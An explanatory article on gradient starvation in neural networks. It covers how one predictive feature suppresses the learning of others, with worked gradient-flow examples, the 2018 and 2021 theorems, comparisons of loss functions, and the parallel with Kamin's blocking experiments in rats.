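# Gradient starvation: why a neural network that fits its labels with one feature ignores others that also predict them

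## What is gradient starvation?

Gradient starvation happens when a neural network learns to predict its labels from one feature of the input and, as a result, learns other predictive features only weakly or not at all. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps, and the errors on the training examples determine the size and direction of each step. Once the network can label the examples correctly using one feature, the errors shrink towards zero, and so do the steps that would have taught it the other features.

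*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2021) demonstrates the effect on points in a plane, which form two classes shaped like interlocking crescents. The network has two layers and 500 hidden rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. When the crescents are slightly too close for a straight line to separate them, the network learns a curved boundary that follows their shape and uses both coordinates. The researchers then shift the points slightly to open a gap of 0.1 between the classes. Horizontal position is now enough to tell the classes apart, and the network learns an almost straight boundary that ignores vertical position. Its training error is negligible and its predictions are confident, but the boundary runs very close to the points.

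After the shift, vertical position still carries information about the class, and the network and the loss are unchanged. The only difference is that the network can now fit the labels without using vertical position.

The usual remedies did not bring the curve back. Pezeshki and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps and report that training longer made no difference. They also tried weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (switching off random units during training), batch normalisation (rescaling the activity inside the network), Adam (an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight), other architectures and another coordinate system. The boundaries they show are averages over ten runs, each with freshly drawn points and initial weights, so one unlucky start cannot explain the result. A penalty on the size of the network's outputs, which they call spectral decoupling, did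 restore the curve. This toy problem isolates the effect well but doesn't show how often it matters in practice.

### The terms

A feature is any property of the input that can help predict the label, such as the horizontal position of a point or the brightness of a photograph. For each input, the network computes a raw score, called the logit, and then converts it into a probability. With two classes labelled +1 and -1, the network predicts +1 when the logit is positive. The margin is the logit multiplied by the true label, so it is negative when the prediction is wrong and large and positive when the prediction is correct and confident.

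Cross-entropy loss measures error from the margin. For two classes, it is log(1 + exp(-margin)). At a margin of 0, where the network is undecided, the loss is about 0.69. At a margin of 5 it is about 0.007, and at -5 it is about 5. Increasing the margin always lowers the loss, though it never reaches zero.

Gradient descent computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), applies gradient descent to the average cross-entropy over the training set and takes no special measures against misleading features.

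Data are linearly separable when a straight line, or a flat surface in higher dimensions, can completely separate the two classes. Usually many such lines exist. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, explain that on such data, a linear model trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that still give every training example a margin of at least 1.

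A core feature has the same relation to the label in every setting of interest, while a shortcut predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that many researchers use as a test, the task is to say whether a person's hair is blond. The hair colour visible in the picture is the core feature. Gender is a shortcut because few of the training images show blond men. Pezeshki and colleagues count 1,387 among roughly 162,000.

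The majority group consists of the examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label, and the minority group consists of those on which it disagrees. Average accuracy can hide a complete failure on the minority group. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, consider a classifier that uses only the shortcut. It is right on the whole majority group and wrong on the whole minority group, so if the minority makes up 1% of the data, the classifier's average accuracy is 99%. Researchers therefore usually report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is zero here.

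Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model trained on and the data it is later used on. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, distinguish two types. In subpopulation shift, the danger is that the model does badly on groups that were rare in training. Their example is the CelebA dataset. In domain shift, the data come from a new source. Their example is a set of tissue images, with training images from three hospitals and test images from a fourth. Quirks of slide staining that helped in training may no longer help at the new hospital.

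Authors disagree about what counts as a spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines it as one that adds information about the label, beyond what the core feature gives, during training but not in deployment. Under that definition, a network uses the feature because doing so improves prediction on the training data. Puli and colleagues study tasks where the core feature already determines the label, as hair colour does in CelebA. Gender then adds no information about the label, and a model could reach zero loss without it, yet ordinary training still produces models that depend on it. The explanation must lie in the training process, and gradient starvation is one candidate.

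Usage also differs in smaller ways. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses "spurious correlation" for a pattern in the data and "shortcut" for a model's use of that pattern. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) also use "shortcut" for features that lower accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data.

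### The chess book

*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) uses a thought experiment to show what goes wrong when a network learns a shortcut. It involves two second-hand books of chess puzzles, one where a previous owner has marked the best moves with red arrows and another where someone has written in the solutions by hand. A reader can learn to use both kinds of markings, or can learn to play chess. Either approach solves further puzzles from the same two books, but only knowing chess helps with a new book.

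Parascandolo and colleagues are mainly concerned with what happens when training pools the two books. Gradient descent averages the signals from all examples, which hides the fact that the red arrows work in only one book. They propose keeping only the weight changes on which the different sources agree. They also observe that training stops once the loss is low enough, so a network that has already fitted the data with shortcuts will not go on to learn what the sources have in common.

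Pezeshki and colleagues apply that simpler observation to a single book. Every page shows positions with their best moves, which is all a learner needs to work out chess. But a network can get every answer right by following the arrows, and once it does, the loss is almost zero and there is no pressure to learn anything else. In their view, the harm comes from never learning chess rather than from learning the arrows, because a network that had learned both could still find a move on a page without arrows.

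This changes what a remedy should do. If the arrows were the problem, training would have to remove them or teach the network to disregard them, and someone would first have to know they were unreliable, perhaps by comparing books. If the missing chess is the problem, it may be enough to keep the network learning after it can fit its labels using the arrows, which could be done with one book. But in a new book whose arrows point to bad moves, a network that knows both the arrows and chess will still choose badly unless chess counts for more in its final score.

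Starvation isn't always harmful. If every future book has reliable arrows, a network loses nothing by ignoring chess, and it may avoid fitting accidental patterns in the training positions. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that starvation protects networks from overfitting in this way when training and test data come from the same distribution. Whether it helps or hurts depends on the data the network is later used on, so it can't be determined from the training loss.

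### From frequent features to strong features

The term "gradient starvation" predates the two-dimensional example. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues coined it in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) for a narrower effect, in which frequent features hinder the learning of rare ones. In their set-up, every example of a class contains one feature, and only some also contain a second. Neither feature occurs in the opposite class, so each predicts the label perfectly wherever it appears. They proved, under strong assumptions, that a network can be confident on all its training examples and still be unsure about an input that contains only the rare feature.

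Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a standard network on photographs of cats and dogs, after brightening the dog pictures and darkening the cat pictures. The network scored 100% on altered test images but 43.2% on the originals, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Whiskers, ears and body outlines were still visible in the training pictures, but the network did not rely on them. The researchers concluded that the most frequent feature had starved the others. The experiment supports that conclusion less firmly than they suggest. The network may have relied on brightness because it was present in every altered picture or because it is a very simple feature, and the test cannot separate these explanations. The low score on the originals also doesn't prove that the network failed to learn the other features, since it may have learned them but given them too little weight.

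In 2021, Pezeshki and colleagues extended the idea from the frequency of features to their strength, and defined it exactly for a simplified, linearised network. Their definition uses a matrix with one row per training example. Each row records how much that example's logit would change in response to a small change in each weight, multiplied by the example's label. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into separate directions, which are the features, and gives each one a size, which is its strength. The network's response to a feature is the sum of the margins over all examples, each weighted by how much of that feature the example contains. One feature starves another if increasing the squared strength of the first would lower the network's response to the second at the end of training.

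A feature can be strong because it appears in many examples and so contributes to many rows of the matrix. It can also be strong because it is large in the examples where it appears.

The features in this definition are mathematical directions, which need not match anything a person would name, such as "hair colour" or "brightness". Researchers who say that gender starves hair colour in CelebA are applying the theory by analogy. The definition compares where training would end for different feature strengths, not how a gradient shrinks during training, although the name and the informal explanation both suggest the latter.

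### Effects with similar names or symptoms

Gradient starvation is different from the vanishing gradient problem. In a deep network, the gradient for an early layer is a product of many factors, at least one for each later layer. If most of the factors are small, the product is tiny, and the early layers hardly learn even while the network is still making many mistakes. In gradient starvation, the gradient is small because the network has stopped making mistakes on its training data, so the training loss is low. This can happen in a network with a single hidden layer, as the crescents show.

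Dead neurons are also distinct from gradient starvation, in which the network succeeds at its training task. If the input to a ReLU unit is negative for every training example, the unit always outputs zero and its incoming weights receive no updates. Tachet des Combes and colleagues treat this as a separate failure. In their analysis, some starting weights make a unit inactive, either from the beginning or during training, and the network fails at its task, giving the correct class a probability of 0.5.

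Simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest feature that fits the labels, is harder to distinguish from starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues list it among several names for the same phenomenon. But starvation is what happens to the remaining features when a network relies on one, and the starved features need not be more complicated. In the 2018 set-up, the starved feature is only rarer than the other one. The tendency towards the max-margin solution is also a separate idea, which Puli and colleagues offer as its own explanation of shortcut learning.

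Some recent papers on language models use the phrase in other senses. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it for the loss of the learning signal in a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the signal is exactly zero. In *ReSPO* (2026), the phrase refers to good answers that have become unlikely during training and so receive almost no corrective update. Neither sense involves competition between features. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) uses the phrase in a sense closer to the original, where common, easy words dominate training before a model has learned the rare, informative ones.

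## Why does learning one feature cut off the gradient to another?

One feature can starve another because gradient descent computes a single error for each training example and uses it to update the weights of every feature in that example.

### The shared error

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, where the logit is the sum of each feature's value times its weight. Under cross-entropy, each example pushes the weight of a feature by an amount proportional to

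sigmoid(-margin) × label × feature value,

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(-z)). This follows from the chain rule. The slope of log(1 + exp(-margin)) is -sigmoid(-margin), and increasing the weight by one unit changes the margin by the label times the feature value.

The error on an example is sigmoid(-margin), the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. It falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.12 at a margin of 2 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. It depends only on the total margin, not on which feature produced it. The label and the feature value stay the same throughout training.

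In a deeper network, too, the push on a weight in any layer is the error times the label times the amount by which changing that weight would change the logit. *Gradient Starvation* assigns each training example a variable that equals the example's remaining error at the end of training. With weight decay, the final weights of the linearised network are a sum over the training examples, and each example contributes in proportion to its remaining error. An example that the network already classifies confidently adds almost nothing to the sum, however many unused features it contains.

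Each example has its own error, so learning one feature weakens the gradient to another only on examples that contain both. In the 2018 set-up of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, the rare feature never occurs without the common one, so the common feature is already reducing the error on every example that could teach the network the rare one. If the rare feature sometimes appeared alone, the error on those examples would stay large until the network learned that feature.

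### A worked example

Suppose two features agree with the label in every training example. The label times the feature value is always 3 for the strong feature and 1 for the weak one, so the margin is three times the strong feature's weight plus the weak feature's weight. Both weights start at zero and follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

The strong feature's weight grows at 3 times the error and the weak feature's weight at 1 times the error. The margin m therefore grows at 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 times the error:

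dm/dt = 10/(1 + exp(m)).

Multiplying both sides by 1 + exp(m) and integrating from m = 0 gives

m + exp(m) = 10t + 1.

The weak feature supplies a tenth of the margin throughout training. The strong feature is three times as large, so its weight grows three times as fast. The model then multiplies that weight by the larger feature, which makes the split 9 to 1.

If the weak feature is the only one in the data, the equation becomes m + exp(m) = t + 1. The table compares the two cases.

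| Time | Error, both features | Weak feature's contribution, both features | Error, weak feature alone | Weak feature's contribution, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 1.50 |
| 15.2 | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 2.61 |

At time 15.2, the margin with both features is 5, and the model is over 99% confident on its training data. On an input that contains only the weak feature, its logit is 0.5, which corresponds to 62% confidence. A model trained on the weak feature alone for the same time would have a logit of 2.61 and be 93% confident. The weak feature is equally informative in both cases, and the only difference is whether the other feature was present during training.

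The weak feature loses most of its gradient early in training. By time 1, the error with both features has fallen to 0.10, about a quarter of what it would be with the weak feature alone. The weak feature's weight keeps growing after that, but its contribution would reach 2.61 only when the total margin reached about 26, which would take more than 20 billion units of time.

If the strong feature reverses at test time, it contributes -4.5 and the weak feature contributes 0.5, so the logit is -4 and the model gives the correct class a probability of about 2%. Starvation is only part of the reason, because even if the weak feature had reached its full 2.61, the logit would be about -1.9 and the model would still be wrong. In this example, starvation does the most harm when the strong feature is missing, and the strong feature's large weight matters more than starvation when that feature reverses.

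The example also depends on the strong feature agreeing with the label every time. Suppose the model has the same weights, but the strong feature is reversed in one of every hundred training examples. The margin on that example is -4 and its error is about 0.98, while the error on each of the other 99 is about 0.007. That one example pushes the weak feature's weight up more than the other 99 combined, and it pushes the strong feature's weight down more than the others push it up. A few counterexamples can therefore supply much of the gradient that the ordinary examples no longer provide.

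### Adding a second layer

In the linear model, the weak feature always keeps its tenth of the margin. A second layer can leave it with much less.

Suppose that each feature has its own path through the network, with one weight in each layer, so that its contribution to the margin is its size times the product of the two weights. The push on each weight is now proportional to the other weight. If the two weights are equal, the contribution c of a feature of size s grows according to

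dc/dt = 2 × s × c × error.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues derived this equation for the output of a two-layer network when each class consists of one repeated example. The c on the right-hand side is new, and it makes growth multiplicative, like compound interest. A feature that contributes little therefore grows slowly and falls further behind one that contributes more.

Suppose both contributions start at 0.01, so neither feature has a head start. The strong feature's growth rate is always three times the weak feature's, so when the strong feature's contribution has grown by some factor, the weak feature's has grown by the cube root of that factor. The strong feature's contribution must grow 500-fold to reach 5. The cube root of 500 is about 7.9, so the weak feature then contributes about 0.08. In the linear model, it would contribute about 0.56 at the same point.

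Without a competitor, the weak feature would grow far more, from 0.01 to about 2.7 in the time the strong feature takes to reach 5. Smaller starting values make the imbalance worse. If both contributions start at 0.001, the weak feature has reached only about 0.02 when the strong one reaches 5.

These curves are flat at first, then steep, then flat again. For most of the early phase, the model's output barely favors either label and the error stays close to 0.5, so neither feature starves the other. The strong feature's contribution just compounds faster. Once that contribution is large, the error falls sharply, before the weak feature has left its own flat phase. Depth therefore widens the gap between the features before the shrinking error cuts off the weak feature's gradient.

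More layers don't keep making this worse. For a path with N weights, Tachet des Combes and colleagues give the growth rate as N × s^(2/N) × c^(2 - 2/N) × error. From the same starting contributions of 0.01, the weak feature reaches about 0.05 with three or four layers and about 0.07 with ten. As layers are added, growth depends more strongly on the feature's current contribution and less strongly on its size, and the two changes roughly offset each other.

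The result also depends on each feature having its own path through the network. If both features feed the same hidden unit, they share its outgoing weight, and growth in that weight helps both equally. Starting from very small incoming weights, the split returns to about 9 to 1. Real networks lie between these cases, so the figure of 0.08 illustrates a tendency and is not a prediction for them.

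*Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) describes a related pattern in networks that combine two sensors. Starting from weights near zero, the network first settles at a point where it uses only one sensor and later reaches a point where it uses both, so the second sensor is only delayed. The network can learn the less useful sensor first, as in the paper's toy task, where it starts with the one that reduces the loss less. This is consistent with early growth depending on how fast a feature is learned rather than how useful it is.

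### Is cross-entropy to blame?

The derivation above applies to any loss that depends only on the margin, although Pezeshki and colleagues present starvation as a product of cross-entropy. For any such loss, the error is the downward slope of the loss at the current margin, and all the features in an example share it.

Two common alternatives are squared loss, (1 - margin)²/2, and hinge loss, which is 1 - margin when the margin is below 1 and zero otherwise. The table shows how each affects the linear model with features of sizes 3 and 1.

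| Loss | Error at margin m | Strong and weak contributions | Weak feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1/(1 + exp(m)) | 4.5 and 0.5 at time 15.2, still growing | 2.61 at time 15.2, still growing |
| Squared | 1 - m | 0.9 and 0.1, permanently | 1 |
| Hinge | 1 below m = 1, then 0 | 0.9 and 0.1, permanently | 1 |

The split is the same in every row because the sizes of the features determine it. The loss affects only how fast the model moves and where it stops. Under squared loss, the error shrinks toward zero as the margin approaches 1. Under hinge loss, the error stays constant until the margin reaches 1, then drops to zero. In both cases the weak feature ends with a tenth of what it would have had alone, and further training doesn't change that. Cross-entropy is arguably the mildest of the three, since its error never reaches zero.

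The same holds with two layers. If both contributions start at 0.01, squared loss and hinge loss both end with about 0.95 for the strong feature and 0.05 for the weak one. Tachet des Combes and colleagues favour hinge loss because its gradient stays strong until the task is nearly done, and they show that it reaches a given confidence much faster than cross-entropy. But it speeds up learning of both features by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the balance between them.

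This seems to contradict a conjecture by Pezeshki and colleagues, who suggest that a lack of gradient starvation may explain recent findings that networks trained with squared loss are more robust. They cite *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (Hui and Belkin, 2020), which compared squared loss with cross-entropy on standard tests of language, speech and vision. Squared loss did as well or better on most of the language and speech tasks, while cross-entropy had a slight edge in vision. Squared loss was also less sensitive to the random starting weights. This kind of robustness is different from coping with data where a shortcut fails, so these results give the conjecture little support.

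The mathematics provides a better argument for it. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate their theory with two training examples and two features, where a feature is a singular direction of the gradient matrix. The first feature has weights of 0.8 and 0.6 in the two examples, and the second has weights of -0.6 and 0.8. Let z1 and z2 be the network's responses to the two features. The margin is then 0.8 × z1 - 0.6 × z2 on the first example and 0.6 × z1 + 0.8 × z2 on the second.

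The learning signal for the second feature is -0.6 times the error on one example plus 0.8 times the error on the other. Under squared loss, each error is 1 minus the margin, so the z1 terms cancel and the signal reduces to 0.2 - z2. The final value of z2 is therefore the same however strong the first feature is. Under cross-entropy, the error is a nonlinear function of the margin, so the z1 terms don't cancel. Pezeshki and colleagues found that raising the first feature's strength from 2 to 6, while holding the second's at 2, lowered the network's final response to the second.

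By the formal definition, squared loss causes no starvation in a linearised network, so the conjecture is correct under that definition. But its features are singular directions, which are always at right angles to one another, and two vectors at right angles cannot both have all positive entries. In the toy problem, the second feature points against the label in one of the two examples. Two features that both agree with the label in every example, like those of sizes 3 and 1, therefore cannot be separate singular directions. If their sizes are also constant across examples, they count as a single feature in the theory, so the definition cannot describe one starving the other.

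So the answer depends on what counts as a feature. If the features are the singular directions, cross-entropy couples them in a way that squared loss does not. But when two features both give the right answer on every example, as the arrows and the chess positions do on every page of the chess book, the shared error produces an imbalance under all three losses.

Pezeshki and colleagues point out that squared loss also has a practical drawback. It needs a target value for the output, and that value is hard to choose when some photographs of cats show far more cat-like features than others.

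### The parallel in animal learning

Psychologists found a similar effect in animals decades earlier. In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin (1967) reported experiments with rats that had learned to press a bar for food. While a rat was pressing, Kamin presented a noise, a light or both for three minutes and then gave a brief electric shock. Rats that learned to expect the shock pressed less during the signal. To measure this, he divided the number of presses during the signal by the total number during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the signal had no effect, and a ratio near zero means the rat almost stopped pressing.

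One group of rats had eight trials in which the noise and light together came before a shock. When Kamin then tested the light alone, their ratio was 0.05, so they had learned to fear it. Another group had the same eight trials, but only after sixteen in which the noise alone came before the shock. Their ratio for the light was 0.45, close to the 0.44 of rats that had never been shocked after the light. The earlier training with the noise had prevented almost all learning about the light, an effect known as blocking. More trials with the noise and light together did not remove it.

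Kamin first suspected that the rats were not noticing the light, but he rejected this after an experiment in which no shock followed the combined signal. Those rats quickly learned that the light meant safety, so they must have perceived it. He proposed instead that animals learn about a signal only when the event that follows is surprising, and a shock that the noise already predicts is not surprising. Making the shock stronger when the light was introduced largely restored learning (a ratio of 0.14), but using a strong shock throughout did not (0.36).

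Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, turned the idea of surprise into an equation. Rescorla (2003), in *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning*, restates it for two signals, A and B, that occur together:

change in V_A = k × (λ - (V_A + V_B)),
change in V_B = k × (λ - (V_A + V_B)).

V_A and V_B are the strengths of the two associations, λ is the greatest total strength that the shock can support, and k sets the speed of learning. Both signals share the bracketed error. If earlier training has brought V_A close to λ, the error is close to zero and B gains almost nothing. A stronger shock raises λ and increases the error, so B can then gain strength.

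Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, explain that the Rescorla-Wagner rule is mathematically equivalent to the delta rule, or least-mean-squares rule, for training a network with no hidden layer. The delta rule is gradient descent on squared loss, so blocking is another reason to doubt that competition between features requires cross-entropy.

In blocking, unlike in gradient starvation, the experimenter trains one signal first. Overshadowing, which Pavlov had described, is a closer match. Two signals appear together from the start, and the animal learns mainly about the stronger one. Kamin trained rats with the light and a quiet noise together. The ratio was 0.03 for the light alone and 0.42 for the noise alone, although other rats could learn about the noise when it was the only signal. He explained this as blocking within a single course of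 training, in which the rats learn about the light faster, so it already predicts the shock by the time they would learn about the noise. Pezeshki and colleagues explain gradient starvation in neural networks in nearly the same way. The effect disappeared when Kamin used a stronger shock, which made the rats learn about both signals quickly.

Cross-entropy resembles the Rescorla-Wagner rule less closely than squared loss does. Suppose an animal learns about two signals separately, until each fully predicts the shock, and then meets them together. Their combined strength is 2λ, so the error is negative, and under the Rescorla-Wagner rule both associations should weaken even though the shock still follows. Rescorla describes an experiment by Lattal and Nakajima that found this pattern in rats, with food in place of the shock. Squared loss has the same effect because it penalises a margin above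 its target. The cross-entropy error is always positive, so on training examples like these, overconfidence never makes a network unlearn anything.

Psychologists still disagree about how well the rule describes animals. Holland and Schiffino (2016), in *Prediction errors, attention and associative learning*, say that prediction error is critical to most modern theories, but treat the Rescorla-Wagner model as representing only one class of them. Rescorla himself calls the model "demonstrably incorrect in many ways". It implies that when two equally noticeable signals occur together, their associative strengths must change by the same amount, and some of his later experiments suggest that they don't always do so. Whether animals compute a single shared error is still an open empirical question, but in a network trained by gradient descent, the shared error follows from the chain rule.

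## Under what conditions has starvation been proved?

Two theorems about heavily simplified networks show that one feature can starve another. The starved feature is rarer than its competitor in the 2018 theorem and weaker in the 2021 theorem.

### A common feature and a rare one

Tachet des Combes and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer, under assumptions that let them treat each class as if it had its own hidden unit. Let λ be the fraction of a class's examples that contain both the common feature and the rare one. Let a be the hidden unit's response to the common feature, b its response to the rare feature, and w its outgoing weight. The logit is w × a for an input with only the common feature, w × (a + b) for an input with both, and w × b for an input with only the rare feature. The rare feature never occurs alone in training.

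Under gradient flow on cross-entropy, the two responses grow at the rates

da/dt = w × [λ × error(both) + (1 - λ) × error(common only)],
db/dt = w × λ × error(both).

The equations give both features the same size, so they differ only in frequency.

The proof compares the two rates. The rare feature adds to the margin, so the error on an example with both features is never larger than the error on an example with only the common one. Replacing error(common only) in the first line with the smaller error(both) gives

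da/dt ≥ w × error(both) = (1/λ) × db/dt.

The response to the common feature therefore grows at least 1/λ times as fast as the response to the rare one. If it also starts at least 1/λ times as large, b never exceeds λ × a, and the logit for the rare feature alone never exceeds λ times the logit for the common feature alone.

Training stops once the network reaches a chosen confidence on every training example. For 99.99% confidence, the logit for the common feature must be log(0.9999/0.0001), or about 9.21. If one example in ten contains the rare feature, the logit for that feature alone is at most 0.92, which corresponds to 72% confidence. The table shows the bound for other cases.

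| Share of examples with the rare feature | Training stops at 99% | Training stops at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 86% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% |
| 1% | 51% | 52% |

A rare feature also gets fewer updates, which would slow its learning even without a competing feature. A linear version of the set-up, with w fixed at 1 and λ = 0.1, separates the two effects. When both features are present, the model is only 66% confident on the rare feature by the time it reaches 99.99% on the common one. If the rare feature were the only one, the model would reach about 99.9% on it in the same time. Low frequency alone therefore causes a short delay, and the shared error causes most of the slowdown.

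The theorem limits the network's confidence on an input with only the rare feature, but the network still classifies that input correctly, because b is positive under the proof's assumptions. Tachet des Combes and colleagues write that the network is unable to classify such an input, which is a stronger claim than their theorem supports. The bound also rises if training continues to a higher confidence, so the theorem doesn't rule out that the network eventually learns the rare feature.

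The assumptions are strict. Any two inputs from the same class must have a positive inner product, and any two from different classes must have an inner product of zero or less. Each hidden unit must respond to only one class at the start of training, and its outgoing weight must already have the right sign for that class. Under these conditions, updates from one class's examples never affect how the network learns the other class.

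The proof also requires the common feature to have a head start, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues acknowledge is partly unfair. In an appendix, they remove this requirement and add a correction to the bound. If both responses start at 0.1, and w and a are equal at the end of training, the corrected bound for λ = 0.1 is about 77% instead of 72%, so the head start explains little of the effect.

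### The cats and dogs again

Tachet des Combes and colleagues offer their experiment with brightened dogs and darkened cats as a test of the theorem. They took 12,500 photographs of each animal and rescaled the pixel values to between 0 and 127 for cats and between 128 and 255 for dogs. They then trained a network resembling VGG16, a standard image classifier, on the rescaled photographs without regularisation. It did worse than guessing on the original photographs.

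The theorem covers inputs that lack the common feature, on which the network should be unsure but usually right, so it doesn't predict this failure. Untouched photographs still vary in brightness, but brightness no longer indicates the animal. A network that relies on brightness will misclassify dark dogs and bright cats, whatever else it has learned. A closer test of the theorem would have given every photograph the same average brightness.

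The rescaling also halved the contrast of every picture, so whiskers and outlines were fainter in training than in the original photographs. Networks tend to learn fainter features more slowly, however frequent those features are. Tachet des Combes and colleagues report no result for the same network trained on unaltered photographs. That comparison would have shown how well the network could learn the shapes when brightness didn't help.

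### Turning the network into a linear model

The 2021 theorem replaces frequency with strength, which depends on both how often a feature occurs and how large it is. Size already mattered in the earlier work. Under its assumptions, the time needed to learn a class is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the class's inputs multiplied by its share of the data, so doubling either one roughly halves the time.

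*Gradient Starvation* relies on an approximation based on the neural tangent kernel. For any two inputs, this kernel is the inner product of their gradients, where each gradient lists how much the logit would change if each weight changed slightly. It measures how far a training step on one input moves the logit of the other. In a very wide network, each weight may need to move only slightly to fit the data. If the gradients barely change along the way, the change in the logit is approximately

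sum over weights of (gradient at the start × change in the weight).

This is a linear model whose inputs are the starting gradients. Training can change how much the network uses each feature but cannot create new features, because the random starting weights and the training data determine them all in advance.

As defined earlier, the features are the singular directions of the gradient matrix. Let s_j be the strength of feature j, and let u_ij be its weight in example i. A positive weight means that the feature points towards the correct label in that example, and a negative weight means that it points away. Let z_j be the network's response to the feature, e_i the remaining error on example i, and κ the coefficient of weight decay. At the end of training,

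margin of example i = sum over features of u_ij × z_j,
e_i = sigmoid(-margin of example i),
z_j = (s_j²/κ) × sum over examples of u_ij × e_i.

The features interact in the last line because the response to each feature depends on the remaining errors in the examples that contain it, and those errors depend on the responses to all the features.

Pezeshki and colleagues obtain these equations by rewriting the problem in what mathematicians call its dual form. For a given margin, the cross-entropy loss equals the largest value of

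H(e) - e × margin

over all e between 0 and 1, where H(e) = -e × log(e) - (1 - e) × log(1 - e) is the entropy. Once the errors are fixed, a short formula gives the best weights. That leaves a problem with one unknown for each training example instead of one for each weight.

Solving the dual problem gives the same solution as ordinary training but follows a different path, so the theorem describes only where training ends. It also requires weight decay, because without it cross-entropy on separable data has no finite minimum and there would be no final response to compare.

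### The theorem on strong and weak features

The equations have no simple solution in general, but Pezeshki and colleagues identify two cases where they do. In one, all features have the same strength. In the other, each feature occurs in exactly one example, so each example can be solved separately and strengthening one feature doesn't affect the others.

They then change the second case slightly. There are two examples and two features, and a small positive number δ controls how much each feature appears in the other feature's example.

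| | Weight of feature 1 | Weight of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | √(1 - δ²) | -δ |
| Example 2 | δ | √(1 - δ²) |

By the theorem, if feature 1 is stronger than feature 2, increasing s_1² lowers z_2, the final response to feature 2. This is the paper's definition of starvation.

The proof uses several approximations. It replaces log(1 - e) with -e, which is accurate when the remaining errors are small. Lemma 1 then finds an approximate solution close to the undisturbed one, and the proof keeps only terms proportional to δ. The derivative of z_2 with respect to s_1² comes out as

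-δ × (a positive quantity) × [exp(W(1 + s_1²/κ)) - exp(W(1 + s_2²/κ))],

where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of x × exp(x). Since W increases with its input, the bracket is positive when feature 1 is stronger, and the derivative is negative.

The two-example illustration in the previous section shows why this happens. There, z_2 is proportional to

0.8 × e_2 - 0.6 × e_1.

Strengthening feature 1 reduces both errors. The fall in e_2 weakens the learning signal for feature 2, but the fall in e_1 strengthens it, because feature 2 points the wrong way in example 1 and the error there was reducing that signal. If the features are equally strong, the two margins are equal and these effects cancel. If feature 1 is stronger, example 1 has the larger margin, so its error is closer to zero and falls by less than e_2, and the learning signal for feature 2 weakens overall.

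This argument doesn't require δ to be small. The result still holds in the illustration, where δ is 0.6, well outside the range the proof covers.

A web page accompanying *Gradient Starvation* extends the illustration to a strength of 8 for feature 1, with feature 2 still at 2. The responses below are exact solutions of the equations with κ = 0.1, and include the case where feature 1 is absent.

| Strength of feature 1 | Response to feature 1 | Response to feature 2 |
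|---|---|---|
| 0 (absent) | 0 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 3.71 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 6.23 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 6.96 | 0.28 |

When the strength of feature 1 increases from 2 to 6, the response to feature 2 falls by about a third, as the theorem predicts. But the response is highest when the two features are equally strong, and at a strength of 6 it is about the same as when feature 1 is absent.

The contrast is sharper with less weight decay. For κ = 0.001, the response to feature 2 falls from 1.29 to 0.91 as the strength of feature 1 rises from 2 to 6, but it would be only 0.40 without feature 1. Feature 2 cannot fit both examples by itself, because using it more helps one and harms the other. Feature 1 fits the example that feature 2 gets wrong, so the network can use feature 2 more.

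A feature can therefore count as starved under the formal definition even if the network uses it more than it would without the competitor. But in the informal account, a starved feature is one that the network would have learned well without the competitor.

### When the strong feature is sometimes wrong

The minus sign in the derivative depends on δ being positive. When δ is positive, feature 1 points towards the correct label in both examples, while feature 2 points away from it in one. The theorem therefore shows a strong feature that is always right starving a weak feature that is sometimes wrong.

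Shortcuts usually present the opposite problem, because a shortcut is wrong on the minority group while the core feature may be right on every example. In a two-example version, the strong feature (the shortcut) has weights of 0.8 and -0.6, and the weak feature (the core feature) has weights of 0.6 and 0.8. δ is then negative, and the derivative changes sign.

Strengthening the shortcut now increases the error on the example the shortcut gets wrong, and that error pushes the network to use the core feature. With κ = 0.1, increasing the shortcut's strength from 2 to 6 raises the response to the core feature by less than 1%, and it stays at about 3.71. Under the formal definition, the shortcut doesn't starve the core feature here.

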